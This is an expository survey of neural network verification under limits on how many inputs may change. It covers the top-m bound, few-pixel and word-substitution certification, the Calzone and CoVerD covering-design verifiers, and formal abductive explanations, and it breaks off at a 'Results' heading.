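# Limiting how many inputs may change: cardinality-constrained domains in neural network verification and explanation

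## What is checked when few inputs may change, and what counts as an explanation

Researchers in neural network verification use formal methods to try to prove how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs that were tried. The property they study most is local robustness, which means that no permitted change to a given input alters the network's prediction. Robustness statements differ mainly in which changes they permit. Most work allows small changes to every input value, but a smaller body of work allows only a few values to change at once. Two lines of research use this restriction, one to study robustness and the other to explain predictions.

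Researchers seek proof that a network is robust because of adversarial examples, which are small, carefully chosen changes to an input that make an otherwise accurate network misclassify it. Engineers can search for such changes with attack algorithms, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that a stronger attack may succeed on a network that looked robust against a weaker one.

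### The classifier and the claim

A classifier takes as input a list x of n numbers and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A feature is one of the n numbers or, in studies that count pixels, one pixel with all its colour channels. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 features on either count, but a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 features if each number is counted and 1,024 if each pixel is.

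Write c for the predicted class and f_c for its score. The margin against a rival class j is f_c − f_j, and the prediction holds while every margin is positive. Local robustness over a domain Ω(x), meaning some set of inputs around x, is then the claim that

f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in Ω(x) and every rival class j.

A single x′ that breaks the inequality refutes the claim. A proof has to cover all of them, and there are usually infinitely many.

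### Four ways to limit a change

The most common domain is a box, in which each feature may change by at most ε, independently of the others. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, every pixel of an image may get up to 0.05 lighter or darker at the same time, which is a reasonable model of faint noise.

A count limit m restricts something else, namely how many features may differ from the original at once. On its own it leaves open how far each of them may go. Dvijotham and colleagues wrote down the combination of the two limits in 2018, on the grounds that it often makes sense to bound a perturbation in both respects. The result is the count-limited domain, also called the cardinality-constrained domain:

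Ω^m(x) = all x′ that differ from x in at most m features, each by at most ε.

The few-pixel domain drops the size limit, so that each of the m changed pixels may take any legal value. It models an attacker who repaints a handful of pixels completely. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, work with this domain, and they note that much the same mathematics covers a text classifier when an attacker may replace up to m words. (Papers write the count limit as t, k or even ε. Here it is always m.)

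A certificate of robustness on a box does not certify robustness on a few-pixel domain, or vice versa, because each domain contains images outside the other. Turning one black pixel white takes the image far outside a box with ε = 0.05, and darkening all 784 pixels by 0.01 takes it outside any few-pixel domain with a small m.

### Why the count limit is awkward

If three features are all zero at the original input, and ε = 1 and m = 2, the box is a cube whose corners have coordinates of 1 or −1. The count limit requires at least one feature to stay at zero, so the permitted inputs form three squares that cross in the middle of the cube, one each for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. The union of these squares is not convex, so a straight line between two permitted points can leave the set. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are permitted, but their midpoint (½, ½, ½) is not, because it changes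 all three features.

In general, the domain has one flat piece for every way of choosing m features out of n, and the number of choices grows very fast. For a 28 by 28 image and m = 5, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels, a figure *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses to show why checking them one by one is infeasible. A verifier that took a millisecond per set would need about 77 years for one image.

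Running a standard verifier on the smallest box that contains the whole union loses the count limit. Any feature may be among the m that change, so the box lets every feature use its full range at once. For the count-limited domain, this box is the original ε-box. For the few-pixel domain, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observe, it is the entire space of images, and no useful classifier puts every possible image in the same class.

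### Linear bounds on a ReLU neuron

Fast verifiers mostly rely on linear bound propagation, which bounds a network's outputs above and below by linear functions of its input. This is difficult because neurons can be nonlinear. A ReLU neuron, the usual kind in these studies, computes a weighted sum z of the values it receives and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The verifier first computes an interval [l, u] that contains z for every input in the domain. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is linear over the domain, so the verifier loses no precision there.

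When l < 0 < u, the sign of z can change and the graph of the neuron has a kink, so no single line describes it. The verifier uses two. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, set out the standard pair:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) identifies it as the optimal convex upper bound for the neuron. It still adds error, and wider intervals make the error larger. At z = 0 the neuron outputs 0 while the line gives −ul/(u − l), which is ½ for [−1, 1] and 1 for [−2, 2]. The slope α of the lower line can be chosen. DeepPoly uses whichever of 0 and 1 leaves less area between the two lines, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*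 (2026). A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts α by gradient steps to tighten the final bound.

The verifier works back from the output to the input, replacing each such neuron with one of its two lines, until it has a linear function of x that never exceeds the margin. This function is easy to minimise over a box, because each feature moves to its worse end. When at most m features may change, only the m most damaging ones move (the top-m rule).

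A toy case shows what the error can do. Suppose a margin equals

2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with the original input at (0, 0) and ε = 1. Over the box the two ReLU terms never add up to more than 2, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and the prediction holds. But each of the two sums ranges over [−2, 2]. The upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, which can reach 3, and the verifier's bound on the margin is −0.5. It fails to certify something true. Now let only one of the two features change, so that m = 1. Each sum stays within [−1, 1], the upper lines add up to x₁ + 1, and the bound on the margin rises to 0.5, which happens to be exact. The count limit has narrowed the intervals at the neurons, and the error has shrunk with them.

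### Exact solvers and fast ones

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can certify every true one. Linear bound propagation is sound but incomplete, as the toy case illustrates. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the network may violate the property or the linear bounds may be too loose to prove it. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that current tools use floating-point arithmetic, so their soundness guarantees hold only up to rounding.

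Exact solvers avoid the loss by treating each kinked neuron as a choice between its two linear cases and searching through the combinations. Some encode the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which certain variables must be whole numbers. Marabou, a widely used exact solver, handles the neurons' cases directly. Exact solvers may take time exponential in the size of the network, and Dvijotham and colleagues prove that finding the worst margin exactly is NP-hard. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) say in *FAME*, a paper on explanations, that Marabou runs only on CPUs and does not scale to large networks.

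The strongest current tools combine the two approaches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the yearly competition for verifiers, ranks α,β-CROWN first of thirteen entries. That tool computes linear bounds on a GPU and, where they fail, splits the problem into cases and bounds each case again (branch and bound). It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks because some benchmarks are very large. The smallest networks have about a hundred parameters, while the largest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry that came ninth, searched for a counterexample, then tried linear bounds, and returned "unknown" if neither worked. The scoring reflects the field's concern for soundness. A correct result earned 10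 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong result lost 150 points.

### What counts as an explanation

Robustness verification checks whether a prediction stays the same throughout a domain of allowed inputs. A related problem is to find an abductive explanation, which is a set of features such that fixing them at their original values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take within the domain. The name comes from abduction in logic, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gave an early version for machine learning.

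In the original definition, the other features can take any of their possible values, which is a severe requirement for an image classifier. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, restrict them to within a distance ε of the original input. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this as a trade-off, in which explanations are no longer globally valid but researchers can compute them with existing robustness tools. To test whether a set of features is an explanation, a verifier checks whether the network is robust when those features are fixed and the others vary within the restricted domain.

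By this definition, the set of all features is always an explanation, though a useless one, and if the network is robust on the whole domain, the empty set is an explanation too. Researchers look for small explanations, and they distinguish minimal from minimum ones. An explanation is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), fixing x₂ and x₃ guarantees the output, but fixing either one alone does not, so {x₂, x₃} is minimal. It is not minimum, because {x₁} is also an explanation and has only one feature.

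Minimal explanations are much easier to compute than minimum ones. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) explains that, because fixing more features never invalidates a guarantee, a set is minimal if no single feature can be removed from it. An algorithm can therefore find a minimal explanation with about one verifier query per feature, without checking every smaller subset, although each query may itself be hard. Finding a minimum explanation for a neural network is harder still. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which complexity theorists believe puts it beyond NP. Nearly all practical methods therefore settle for minimal explanations. With an incomplete verifier, the result may not be quite minimal, because the verifier may be too imprecise to show that some of the remaining features could safely vary.

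In the strict sense of Huang and colleagues, a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal explanation of the prediction. Their example is a classifier with four binary features that outputs 1 when at least two of the first three are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the minimal explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so only feature 4 is irrelevant.

Papers that compute explanations with verifiers use "irrelevant" more loosely, for a feature left out of one particular explanation, for one input and one ε. Feature 3 is irrelevant in this sense if the algorithm returns {1, 2}, but not if it returns {1, 3}. Boumazouza and colleagues describe such pixels as "certified to have no influence on the model's decision", but the certificate establishes only that the decision stays the same when these features vary together by up to ε and the features in the explanation stay fixed.

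Freeing a feature means certifying that it may vary together with the features already freed. In the same four-feature example, either feature 1 or feature 2 can safely vary alone, but if both vary, the count can fall to one, which changes the output. For this reason, algorithms have tended to free features one at a time, and freeing them in batches requires a different kind of certificate.

### Two uses of a count limit

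In the work of Deng and colleagues and of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, the limit on how many pixels may change is part of the property to be proved. The property is that altering up to m pixels cannot change the prediction, and m appears in the certificate. A larger m makes the claim stronger and harder to prove.

Boumazouza and colleagues use the limit to prove that a set A of features can be freed, meaning that all the features in A may vary by up to ε while the others stay fixed. Every such input differs from x in at most as many features as A contains. If A has no more than m members, all these inputs lie in Ω^m(x), so any linear bound that is valid on Ω^m(x) is valid for them. Such a bound can be tighter than one for the full box, for the reason shown in the toy case. The conclusion about A does not involve m, so the algorithm may vary m from one attempt to the next. A poor choice of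 m can leave the explanation larger than necessary but does not make it false.

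## The first verifiers to limit the number of changed inputs, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues combined a count limit with a size limit as one example of the input sets their verification method could handle. The method requires only that the largest value of a linear function over the set of permitted inputs be easy to find. Convex sets such as the box usually meet this condition, and so do some sets that are far from convex, including the count-limited domain.

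### A bound that treats each layer separately

The verifier treats the network as a chain of equations. Each layer computes weighted sums z = Wx + b and passes them through an activation function such as ReLU. The verifier maximises the margin with its sign reversed, so a negative maximum proves robustness against a rival class. The search is hard because each layer depends on the one before it.

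Dvijotham and colleagues use a Lagrangian relaxation, a standard tool of optimisation. The verifier drops the requirement that the equations hold and adds a penalty term for each one to the quantity it is maximising. Each penalty term is the amount by which the equation fails times a number called a multiplier. A real pass through the network satisfies every equation, so its penalty terms are zero and its value does not change. The relaxed search covers all the real passes and many impossible ones, so its maximum is at least as large as the true maximum for any choice of multipliers.

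Without the equations nothing connects the layers, and the verifier can maximise over each of them on its own. For a single neuron this is a one-dimensional problem on an interval [l, u]. With ReLU it is enough to compare the two ends and zero. The domain of permitted inputs appears in only one term,

f₀(μ) = max over x′ in Ω(x) of [−(Wᵀμ)·x′ − b·μ],

where W and b belong to the first layer and μ contains that layer's multipliers. The expression in brackets is linear in x′, which is where the condition on the domain comes from. The verifier then adjusts all the multipliers step by step to push the total down. This outer problem is convex, and the verifier can stop at any step and still have a valid bound.

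The paper's appendix works out f₀ for several kinds of input set. For a norm ball, f₀ has a closed formula. If the features represent the edges of a graph and each permitted input marks out a spanning tree (a set of edges that joins all the nodes without forming a loop), a textbook algorithm finds the maximum. For a limit on how many inputs may change, f₀ is a sum of the m largest terms, and the next part derives this result.

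This generality limits what the method can certify. The method returns the same bound for a set as for its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, because a linear function has the same maximum on both. In the earlier example with three features, the convex hull includes the forbidden midpoint (½, ½, ½). If the prediction changes there, the verifier cannot certify the domain, even when every permitted input is safe.

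None of the paper's experiments tests the count limit. The experiments on MNIST (28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes) limit only the size of each change. Two others bound how often a classifier of GitHub projects could switch its prediction when each input moves by up to 3%, and how far an attacker could shift the sum of two recognised digits with a fixed total amount of change across both images. The paper therefore gives a definition and a formula for the count-limited domain, but no evidence of how tight the bounds are in practice.

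### The top-m rule

Take a linear function g(x′) = w·x′ + b and write each permitted input as x′ = x + d, where d is the change. At most m entries of d differ from zero, and none is larger than ε in absolute value. Then

g(x′) = g(x) + w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ.

Suppose first that the set S of features that may change is already fixed. The terms do not interact, so each is largest when dᵢ has the sign of wᵢ and size ε, and it then contributes |wᵢ|ε. The most that g can rise is the sum of these contributions over S. It remains to choose S, and since no contribution is negative, the best choice is the m features with the largest ones. Hence

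max g over Ω^m(x) = g(x) + the sum of the m largest values of |wᵢ|ε.

The minimum is g(x) minus the same sum. Both values are exact, because some permitted input reaches each of them.

With weights (3, −2, 1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the contributions are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. For m = 2, the function rises by at most 0.5, when the first feature goes up by 0.1 and the second goes down by 0.1. Over the box, where all four features may change, it can rise by 0.65. The difference is modest because the two largest contributions make up most of the total. If 784 features had equal weights and m were 5, the box would allow a rise almost 157 times as large as the count limit does.

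The rule avoids the combinatorial explosion described earlier, because the verifier has to rank the n contributions to a linear function only once. If features have unequal ranges, for instance because a pixel near white can hardly get lighter, the verifier replaces |wᵢ|ε with the most that feature i can add within its own range. Dvijotham and colleagues give this more general form in their appendix. They state it for inputs with at most m non-zero entries, whereas their domain limits the number of changed entries, but the two agree once every feature is measured from its original value.

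A network is not linear, so the benefit depends on where in the computation the verifier applies the rule. The verifier needs an interval for each neuron before it can compute the Lagrangian bound. According to Dvijotham and colleagues, the simplest way to get these intervals is interval arithmetic on the range of each feature, which ignores m. For the toy margin from the previous section, the wide intervals of the box give upper lines that add up to x₁ + 2. This function depends on only one feature, so even for m = 1 the top-m rule gives the same maximum as the box, and the verifier still fails. The count limit helped in the previous section only because it had already narrowed the intervals at the neurons.

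The Lagrangian method does no better here when it starts from the wide intervals, because for ReLU networks its best bound equals that of a linear program built on the same upper lines. As a remedy, the paper describes running the relaxation for individual neurons as well, with the input constraint included. That would bring the count limit into the intervals but would require many extra optimisations.

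### Pixels: the rule in the first layer

Two years later, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), at the University of Maryland and Cornell, put the rule into the first layer, where it is exact. Their paper, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, mainly addresses attackers who may repaint one small square of an image, as a sticker would. It also gives what they call preliminary results for the few-pixel domain, where a "sparse" attack may repaint any m pixels, adjacent or not.

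Their verifier uses interval bound propagation, which is less precise than linear bound propagation but takes less computation. It computes an interval for every neuron from the intervals of the previous layer and does not track how neurons depend on one another. For sparse attacks, only the first layer is handled differently. In that layer, the weighted sum of neuron i can differ from its original value by at most the sum of its m largest absolute weights. This is the top-m rule with ε = 1, since pixel values run from 0 to 1. The bound is slightly looser than necessary because it allows a black pixel to get darker as well as lighter. The rule also counts individual input values rather than pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later extended it to pixels with several colour channels and measured its weakness.

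Chiang and colleagues used these bounds to train and check networks. In training, the worst-case margins replace the ordinary class scores in the loss function, so the network learns weights for which even crude intervals are good enough for a proof. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the result. The fully connected network had one hidden layer of 255 neurons. The convolutional networks in the table had first-layer filters of 3 by 3 pixels for MNIST and 13 by 13 for CIFAR-10.

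| Data | m | Accuracy without attack, fully connected | Certified accuracy, fully connected | Certified accuracy, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.4% | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| MNIST | 4 | 97.8% | 90.8% | 75.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 95.2% | 86.8% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 48.4% | 40.0% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 42.2% | 31.2% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37.0% | 25.6% | 15.3% |

Every certificate in the table depends on the count limit, because without it the domain would contain all possible images. The MNIST result for m = 4 is close to the 91.5% that the group certified against a 2 by 2 patch. The verifier checked the 729 possible positions of that patch one at a time, whereas a single pass through the network covered all of the roughly 16 billion ways to choose four arbitrary pixels.

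The networks were poor classifiers on CIFAR-10 to begin with. Random ablation, a certificate based on random masking that a later section explains, did better on CIFAR-10, where it used a much larger network, but worse on MNIST.

Fully connected networks rarely beat convolutional ones on images. They probably do here because the rule discards more of the contributions to each first-layer neuron. A fully connected neuron takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input, so with m = 4 the rule discards 780 contributions. A neuron with a 3 by 3 filter takes nine pixels, so the rule discards only five contributions, and with m = 10 it would discard none. After the first layer, the method uses ordinary interval arithmetic, which can combine bounds based on different sets of m changed pixels in different parts of the image. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first filters on CIFAR-10 to tighten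 the intervals, but the fully connected network still did much better.

### Words: a scaled simplex

Meanwhile, researchers had encountered the same problem in text, where an attacker replaces a few words with synonyms or mistypes a few letters. Here a feature is one position in the sentence, and m is the number of positions that may change. The network represents the word or letter at each position as a list of numbers, called its embedding, so a single substitution changes a whole block of inputs.

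Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, enclosed the permitted sentences in a simplex, because a plain box around all the substitutions would include sentences in which every symbol had changed. When only one substitution was allowed (m = 1), they took the convex hull of the original sentence and all its variants with a single substitution. For larger m, they stretched this shape away from the original sentence by a factor of m. The stretched shape contains every sentence with m substitutions, because the combined change d₁ + … + dₘ is the average of the m stretched changes m·d₁, …, m·dₘ.

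The verifier again applies the count limit at the first layer. It evaluates that layer at each corner of the simplex, takes the smallest and largest value for each neuron, and continues with interval arithmetic. The resulting bound lets a neuron's value rise by up to m times the largest single contribution, whereas the top-m rule would add up the m largest contributions. In the example with four weights and m = 2, the simplex gives 0.6, the box gives 0.65, and the exact value is 0.5. With m = 3, the simplex gives 0.9, which is looser than the box. In general, when a neuron depends on at most m positions, the simplex bound is no tighter than one that lets all of those positions take their worst substitutes.

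Even so, the bounds were useful in training. Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks with m = 3 and checked them for m from 1 to 6. Text has an advantage over images here because the permitted variants are finite in number, and for small m a computer can try them all. The team could therefore measure true robustness as well as what the verifier could prove.

The clearest results came from tests with typing errors in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. An ordinary network classified 79.8% of the test sentences correctly, but only 10.3% remained correct under every combination of up to three typos. A network given adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data, classified 74.9% of sentences correctly under the attack algorithm but only 25.8% under exhaustive checking. The network trained with the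 simplex bounds reached 73.1% under exhaustive checking, though its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell to 74.2%.

The differences were much smaller for synonyms. The exhaustive figures were 69.8% for the ordinary network, 74.6% after adversarial training and 76.5% after training with the bounds. Synonyms also produced far fewer variants to defend against, at most 5,136 for a sentence with three replaced words, compared with about 1.4 million for one with three typos.

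Huang and colleagues report that the method gave very loose bounds on networks that had not been trained for it. They suspected that the simplex was too large because synonyms can have distant embeddings. When they switched to embeddings that place synonyms closer together, the number of sentences the verifier could certify rose by up to 33.2%.

### Words: an exact step at the end

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presented an exact way to count changed words. Its main contribution was auto_LiRPA, a software library that carries out linear bound propagation on almost any network architecture without new derivations by hand. When the input set changes, only the last step, called concretization, has to change. In this step, the library computes the extreme values of the finished linear bounds.

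When at most m words may be replaced, Xu and colleagues perform this step by dynamic programming. The algorithm goes through the sentence from left to right and records, for each j up to m, the lowest value the linear function can take with j replacements so far. At each word, it either keeps the original or replaces it with the synonym that lowers the function most. Since each position adds a separate term to the function, the top-m rule would give the same answer if the effect of that synonym took the place of |wᵢ|ε.

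They tested the method on sentiment classifiers, including a small Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. With ordinary training, this network classified 82.0% of sentences correctly. Interval bound propagation certified 0.6% for every value of m, because their implementation of it ignores the count limit. Linear bounds certified 65.0% for one replaced word, 44.5% for three and 38.7% for six. Linear bounds are tighter than intervals even without the limit, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the limit's effect, but the fall from 65.0% to 38.7% comes from m alone. It is unclear how much of this fall reflects real weaknesses of the network, because they did not check the variants exhaustively. Linear bounds certified no sentences for an ordinarily trained LSTM, an older kind of network for text.

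The count limit mattered much less after certified training. In the main training schedule, the last epochs used only interval bounds, so the networks learned to withstand any number of replacements. Xu and colleagues applied the limit m only when checking the networks. A Transformer trained this way had a certified accuracy of 77.4% for every m from 1 to 6. An alternative schedule used the linear bounds throughout, with m = 1. That network reached 77.0% for one replacement and 73.9% for six, so training with the limit did not improve certified accuracy even at m = 1.

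The paper does not use the simplex for its interval bounds. It points out that the simplex requires a first layer made only of weighted sums, and that in a Transformer whose first layer handles each position separately, the simplex gives looser bounds than assuming that all the words may change.

In 2026, Boumazouza and colleagues brought the count-limited domain into the search for explanations. They cite Xu and colleagues as the earlier work that studied this domain in verification. Xu and colleagues limit the number of changed words, but their formula for numerical inputs covers norm balls and does not cover limits on the number of changed pixels. The domain that Boumazouza and colleagues define is the one in Dvijotham and colleagues' paper.

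## Calzone and CoVerD: covering every small set of pixels with larger sets

The verifiers described so far bound the whole count-limited domain in one pass and have no fallback if the bound is inconclusive. *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) presents Calzone, a verifier that instead proves robustness on the few-pixel domain through many separate checks on boxes. Here a feature is a pixel with all its colour channels, so changing three pixels of a colour photograph can alter nine input values.

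### From few pixels to boxes

If each pixel in a chosen set can take any value from 0 to 1 and all other pixels keep their original values, the possible images form a box, with zero-width intervals for the fixed pixels. An ordinary box verifier can handle this without modification. When only a few pixels vary, the intervals at the neurons stay narrow and the linear bounds have a good chance of succeeding.

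Every image in the few-pixel domain lies in a box of this kind with m varying pixels. A verifier could check one box for each set of m pixels, but there are far too many sets. Calzone avoids most of these checks by verifying larger sets. If the network is robust when k pixels vary freely, with k larger than m, it is also robust when any m of them vary, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. A single proof for 50 pixels covers all 2,118,760 sets of five pixels among them.

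That proof is harder than the property requires, because it has to hold even when all 50 pixels change at once. A network may withstand any five changes but fail under 50, and even if it withstands all 50, the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove it. Larger sets require fewer checks, but more of those checks fail, so Calzone has to find a good compromise for each image.

Unlike the top-m rule, the verifier here uses the count limit only to determine which sets of pixels it must cover, not to compute the bound on each box.

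### Covering designs

Calzone needs a collection of k-pixel sets such that every set of m pixels lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) defines a (v, k, t) covering design as a family of k-element subsets of a v-element set, called blocks, such that every t-element subset lies in at least one block. For Calzone, v is the number of pixels and t is the count limit m.

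The Fano plane is a small example with v = 7, k = 3 and t = 2. Its blocks are

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7} and {3,5,6}.

Seven points form 21 pairs, and each triple contains three pairs. The seven triples cover every pair exactly once, so no smaller collection of triples could cover them all. For an image of seven pixels and m = 2, a verifier could check these seven boxes instead of 21. If the check on {1,2,3} alone failed, the verifier would then check {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, making ten checks in total.

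Coverings this efficient are rare, but the same counting argument gives a lower limit on the size of any covering. A block of k pixels contains a fixed number of sets of m pixels, and the blocks together must contain every such set in the image. Gordon and colleagues quote a slightly stronger limit, the Schönheim bound. For a 28 by 28 image and m = 5, it requires at least 9.7 billion blocks of 10 pixels, 17 million blocks of 30, 1.2 million of 50 or 36,000 of 100. Doubling the block size from 50 to 100 cuts the minimum about 32-fold, which is why large sets are worth attempting even when many of the proofs fail.

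Actual coverings are larger than these minimums. A result of Erdős and Spencer, quoted by Gordon and colleagues, shows that some covering contains each set of t elements at most 1 + ln C(k, t) times on average, where C(k, t) is the number of t-element subsets of a block. This bound is about 16 for blocks of 50 elements and t = 5. For fixed k and t, the best possible average approaches 1 as v grows.

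### How Calzone plans and runs the checks

Calzone first picks random sets of k pixels for various sizes k, runs the box verifier on them, and records how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes. It then uses dynamic programming to choose the starting block size and, for each size, how small the new blocks should be after a failure.

In its simplest form, the calculation works upwards from the smallest sets. Let c(s) be the average time to check a block of s pixels, p(s) the share of such checks that succeed, and N(s, k) the number of k-pixel blocks needed to cover every m-pixel subset of an s-pixel block. The expected time to settle a block of s pixels is

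T(s) = c(s) + (1 − p(s)) × the smallest value of N(s, k) × T(k) over all k from m to s − 1.

The first term is the time the check takes. The second applies only if the check fails, and is the time needed to split the block in the fastest way. Blocks of exactly m pixels cannot be split, so for them the second term is the time an exact solver takes.

Suppose that m = 3, the image has 784 pixels, and all checks take equally long. Suppose also that sets of 30 pixels always pass, sets of 50 pass three times in four, and the number of blocks equals the Schönheim bound. Starting at 30 pixels then takes 19,757 checks. Starting at 50 takes 4,265 checks, of which about 1,066 fail, and each failed block splits into seven blocks of 30. The total is about 11,700 checks, so starting at 50 is much faster. It would be slower only if more than about half of the 50-pixel checks failed.

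Success rates measured on random sets can make such a plan too optimistic. A block that fails probably contains some of the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, which makes its subsets harder to prove robust than random sets of the same size. A bad estimate slows Calzone down but does not affect the correctness of its result.

Once the plan is fixed, Calzone builds a covering of the whole image and runs an existing incomplete verifier on the box for each block. It sets aside the blocks that pass, covers each block that fails with smaller blocks, and repeats the process on those. If a block of exactly m pixels fails, Calzone encodes it as a mixed-integer program, which an exact solver can settle.

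### Why the procedure is sound and complete

If an image differs from the original in at most m pixels, the changed pixels all lie in some block of the first covering. If the box verifier proved that block robust, the prediction holds for this image. Otherwise, the changed pixels also lie in one of the smaller blocks that replaced it, and the same reasoning applies to that block. So when Calzone reports that the network is robust, it has proved robustness on a box that contains the image. The procedure is therefore sound if the box verifier and the mixed-integer solver are sound.

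Completeness depends on the last step, in which an exact solver checks blocks of exactly m pixels. Each split produces strictly smaller blocks, so splitting ends at this size at the latest. If the network is robust, the exact solver proves every block it receives. If the network is not robust, some set of m pixels allows an adversarial example, and no sound verifier can certify a block that contains this set. Calzone keeps splitting such blocks until the set itself reaches the exact solver, which finds the example. An imprecise box verifier makes the process slower but does not affect this guarantee. Completeness also assumes unlimited time, and a run that reaches its time limit gives no answer.

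In the abstract of the talk *Neural Network Robustness Verification of Few-Pixel Attacks*, Shapira (2025) describes Calzone as the first sound and complete verifier for few-pixel attacks.

### Blocks of different sizes in CoVerD

The number of boxes was still very high. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, a successor to Calzone that changes the first covering. After a failure, it splits blocks as Calzone does.

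Good coverings of a whole image are hard to build. Gordon and colleagues describe a greedy method that repeatedly adds the block with the most uncovered subsets, but it must keep a list of all possible blocks, and their tables stop at 32 points. Finite geometries give much better coverings. The Fano plane is the smallest projective plane, and its points can be written as the seven triples of zeros and ones other than (0, 0, 0). Each block contains the points that satisfy one linear equation modulo 2. For example, "first entry = 0" gives the block (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1). Larger geometries use more coordinates or a larger number system, and they cover triples, quadruples and bigger sets in the same way. But they exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 is not one of them.

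An induced covering avoids this restriction. It starts from a geometry with more points than the image has pixels, assigns the pixels to randomly chosen points and deletes the rest. Every set of m pixels still lies in some block, because it did before the deletion. But the blocks now differ in size, because they lost different numbers of points. To obtain a proper covering design, Gordon and colleagues pad the short blocks with extra elements and replace each long one with a covering of its own. These replacements can add many blocks. For example, if the target size is 27 and t = 2, a single block of 28 becomes three.

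Verification does not require blocks of equal size, so CoVerD lets the sizes vary and calls the result a covering verification design. For m = 2, this can reduce the number of blocks. A projective plane with 871 points has 871 lines of 30 points each, and every pair of points lies on exactly one line. Deleting 87 points leaves 784, and the lines then have 27 points on average. Used as blocks, these 871 lines cover all 306,936 pairs of pixels. If every block had to contain exactly 27 pixels, the Schönheim bound would require at least 901 blocks.

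Varying the block sizes also has a drawback, because the largest blocks are the most likely to fail. The best covering depends on how the sizes are distributed as well as on their average.

### Choosing a covering without building it

For a given image and m, many geometries could serve as a starting point, and they give very different coverings. The following three would work for 784 pixels and m = 5. The averages and standard deviations describe the blocks after surplus points are deleted.

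| Points in the geometry | Number of blocks | Points per block | Average pixels per block | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,365 | 1,365 | 341 | 196 | 7.9 |
| 1,093 | 99,463 | 121 | 87 | 4.7 |
| 1,023 | 109,221,651 | 31 | 24 | 2.3 |

The covering with 1,365 blocks of 196 pixels is small, but few networks would keep their prediction when that many pixels vary freely, so nearly every block would have to be split. Robustness is much easier to prove on blocks of 24 pixels, but that covering has 109 million of them. Constructing every candidate covering to compare them would take a lot of time and memory.

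CoVerD predicts the distribution of block sizes instead, using a theorem that gives its mean and variance in closed form. For the geometries in the table, both follow from a counting argument. Let the geometry have V points and blocks of K points, and keep n of the points. Every point lies in equally many blocks, so the average block retains

nK/V points.

Every pair of points also lies in equally many blocks, which fixes the variance at

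n × (K/V) × (1 − K/V) × (V − n)/(V − 1).

Neither formula depends on which points are kept. The standard deviations in the table come from this expression, which can be computed without a list of blocks.

CoVerD uses the predicted distribution of block sizes to estimate the total running time of each candidate covering. It combines the expected number of blocks of each size with the likely time per block, including any splits, and selects the covering with the lowest estimate. As in Calzone, a wrong prediction affects only the running time.

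CoVerD then generates the blocks of the chosen covering as they are needed, which keeps memory use low and allows several processors to share the work. Finite geometries suit this approach because each block is the solution set of a few linear equations. A program can compute one block, keep the points that correspond to pixels, send the box to the verifier and discard the block before computing another. The largest covering in the table would take about 2.6 billion pixel indices to store.

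### Results

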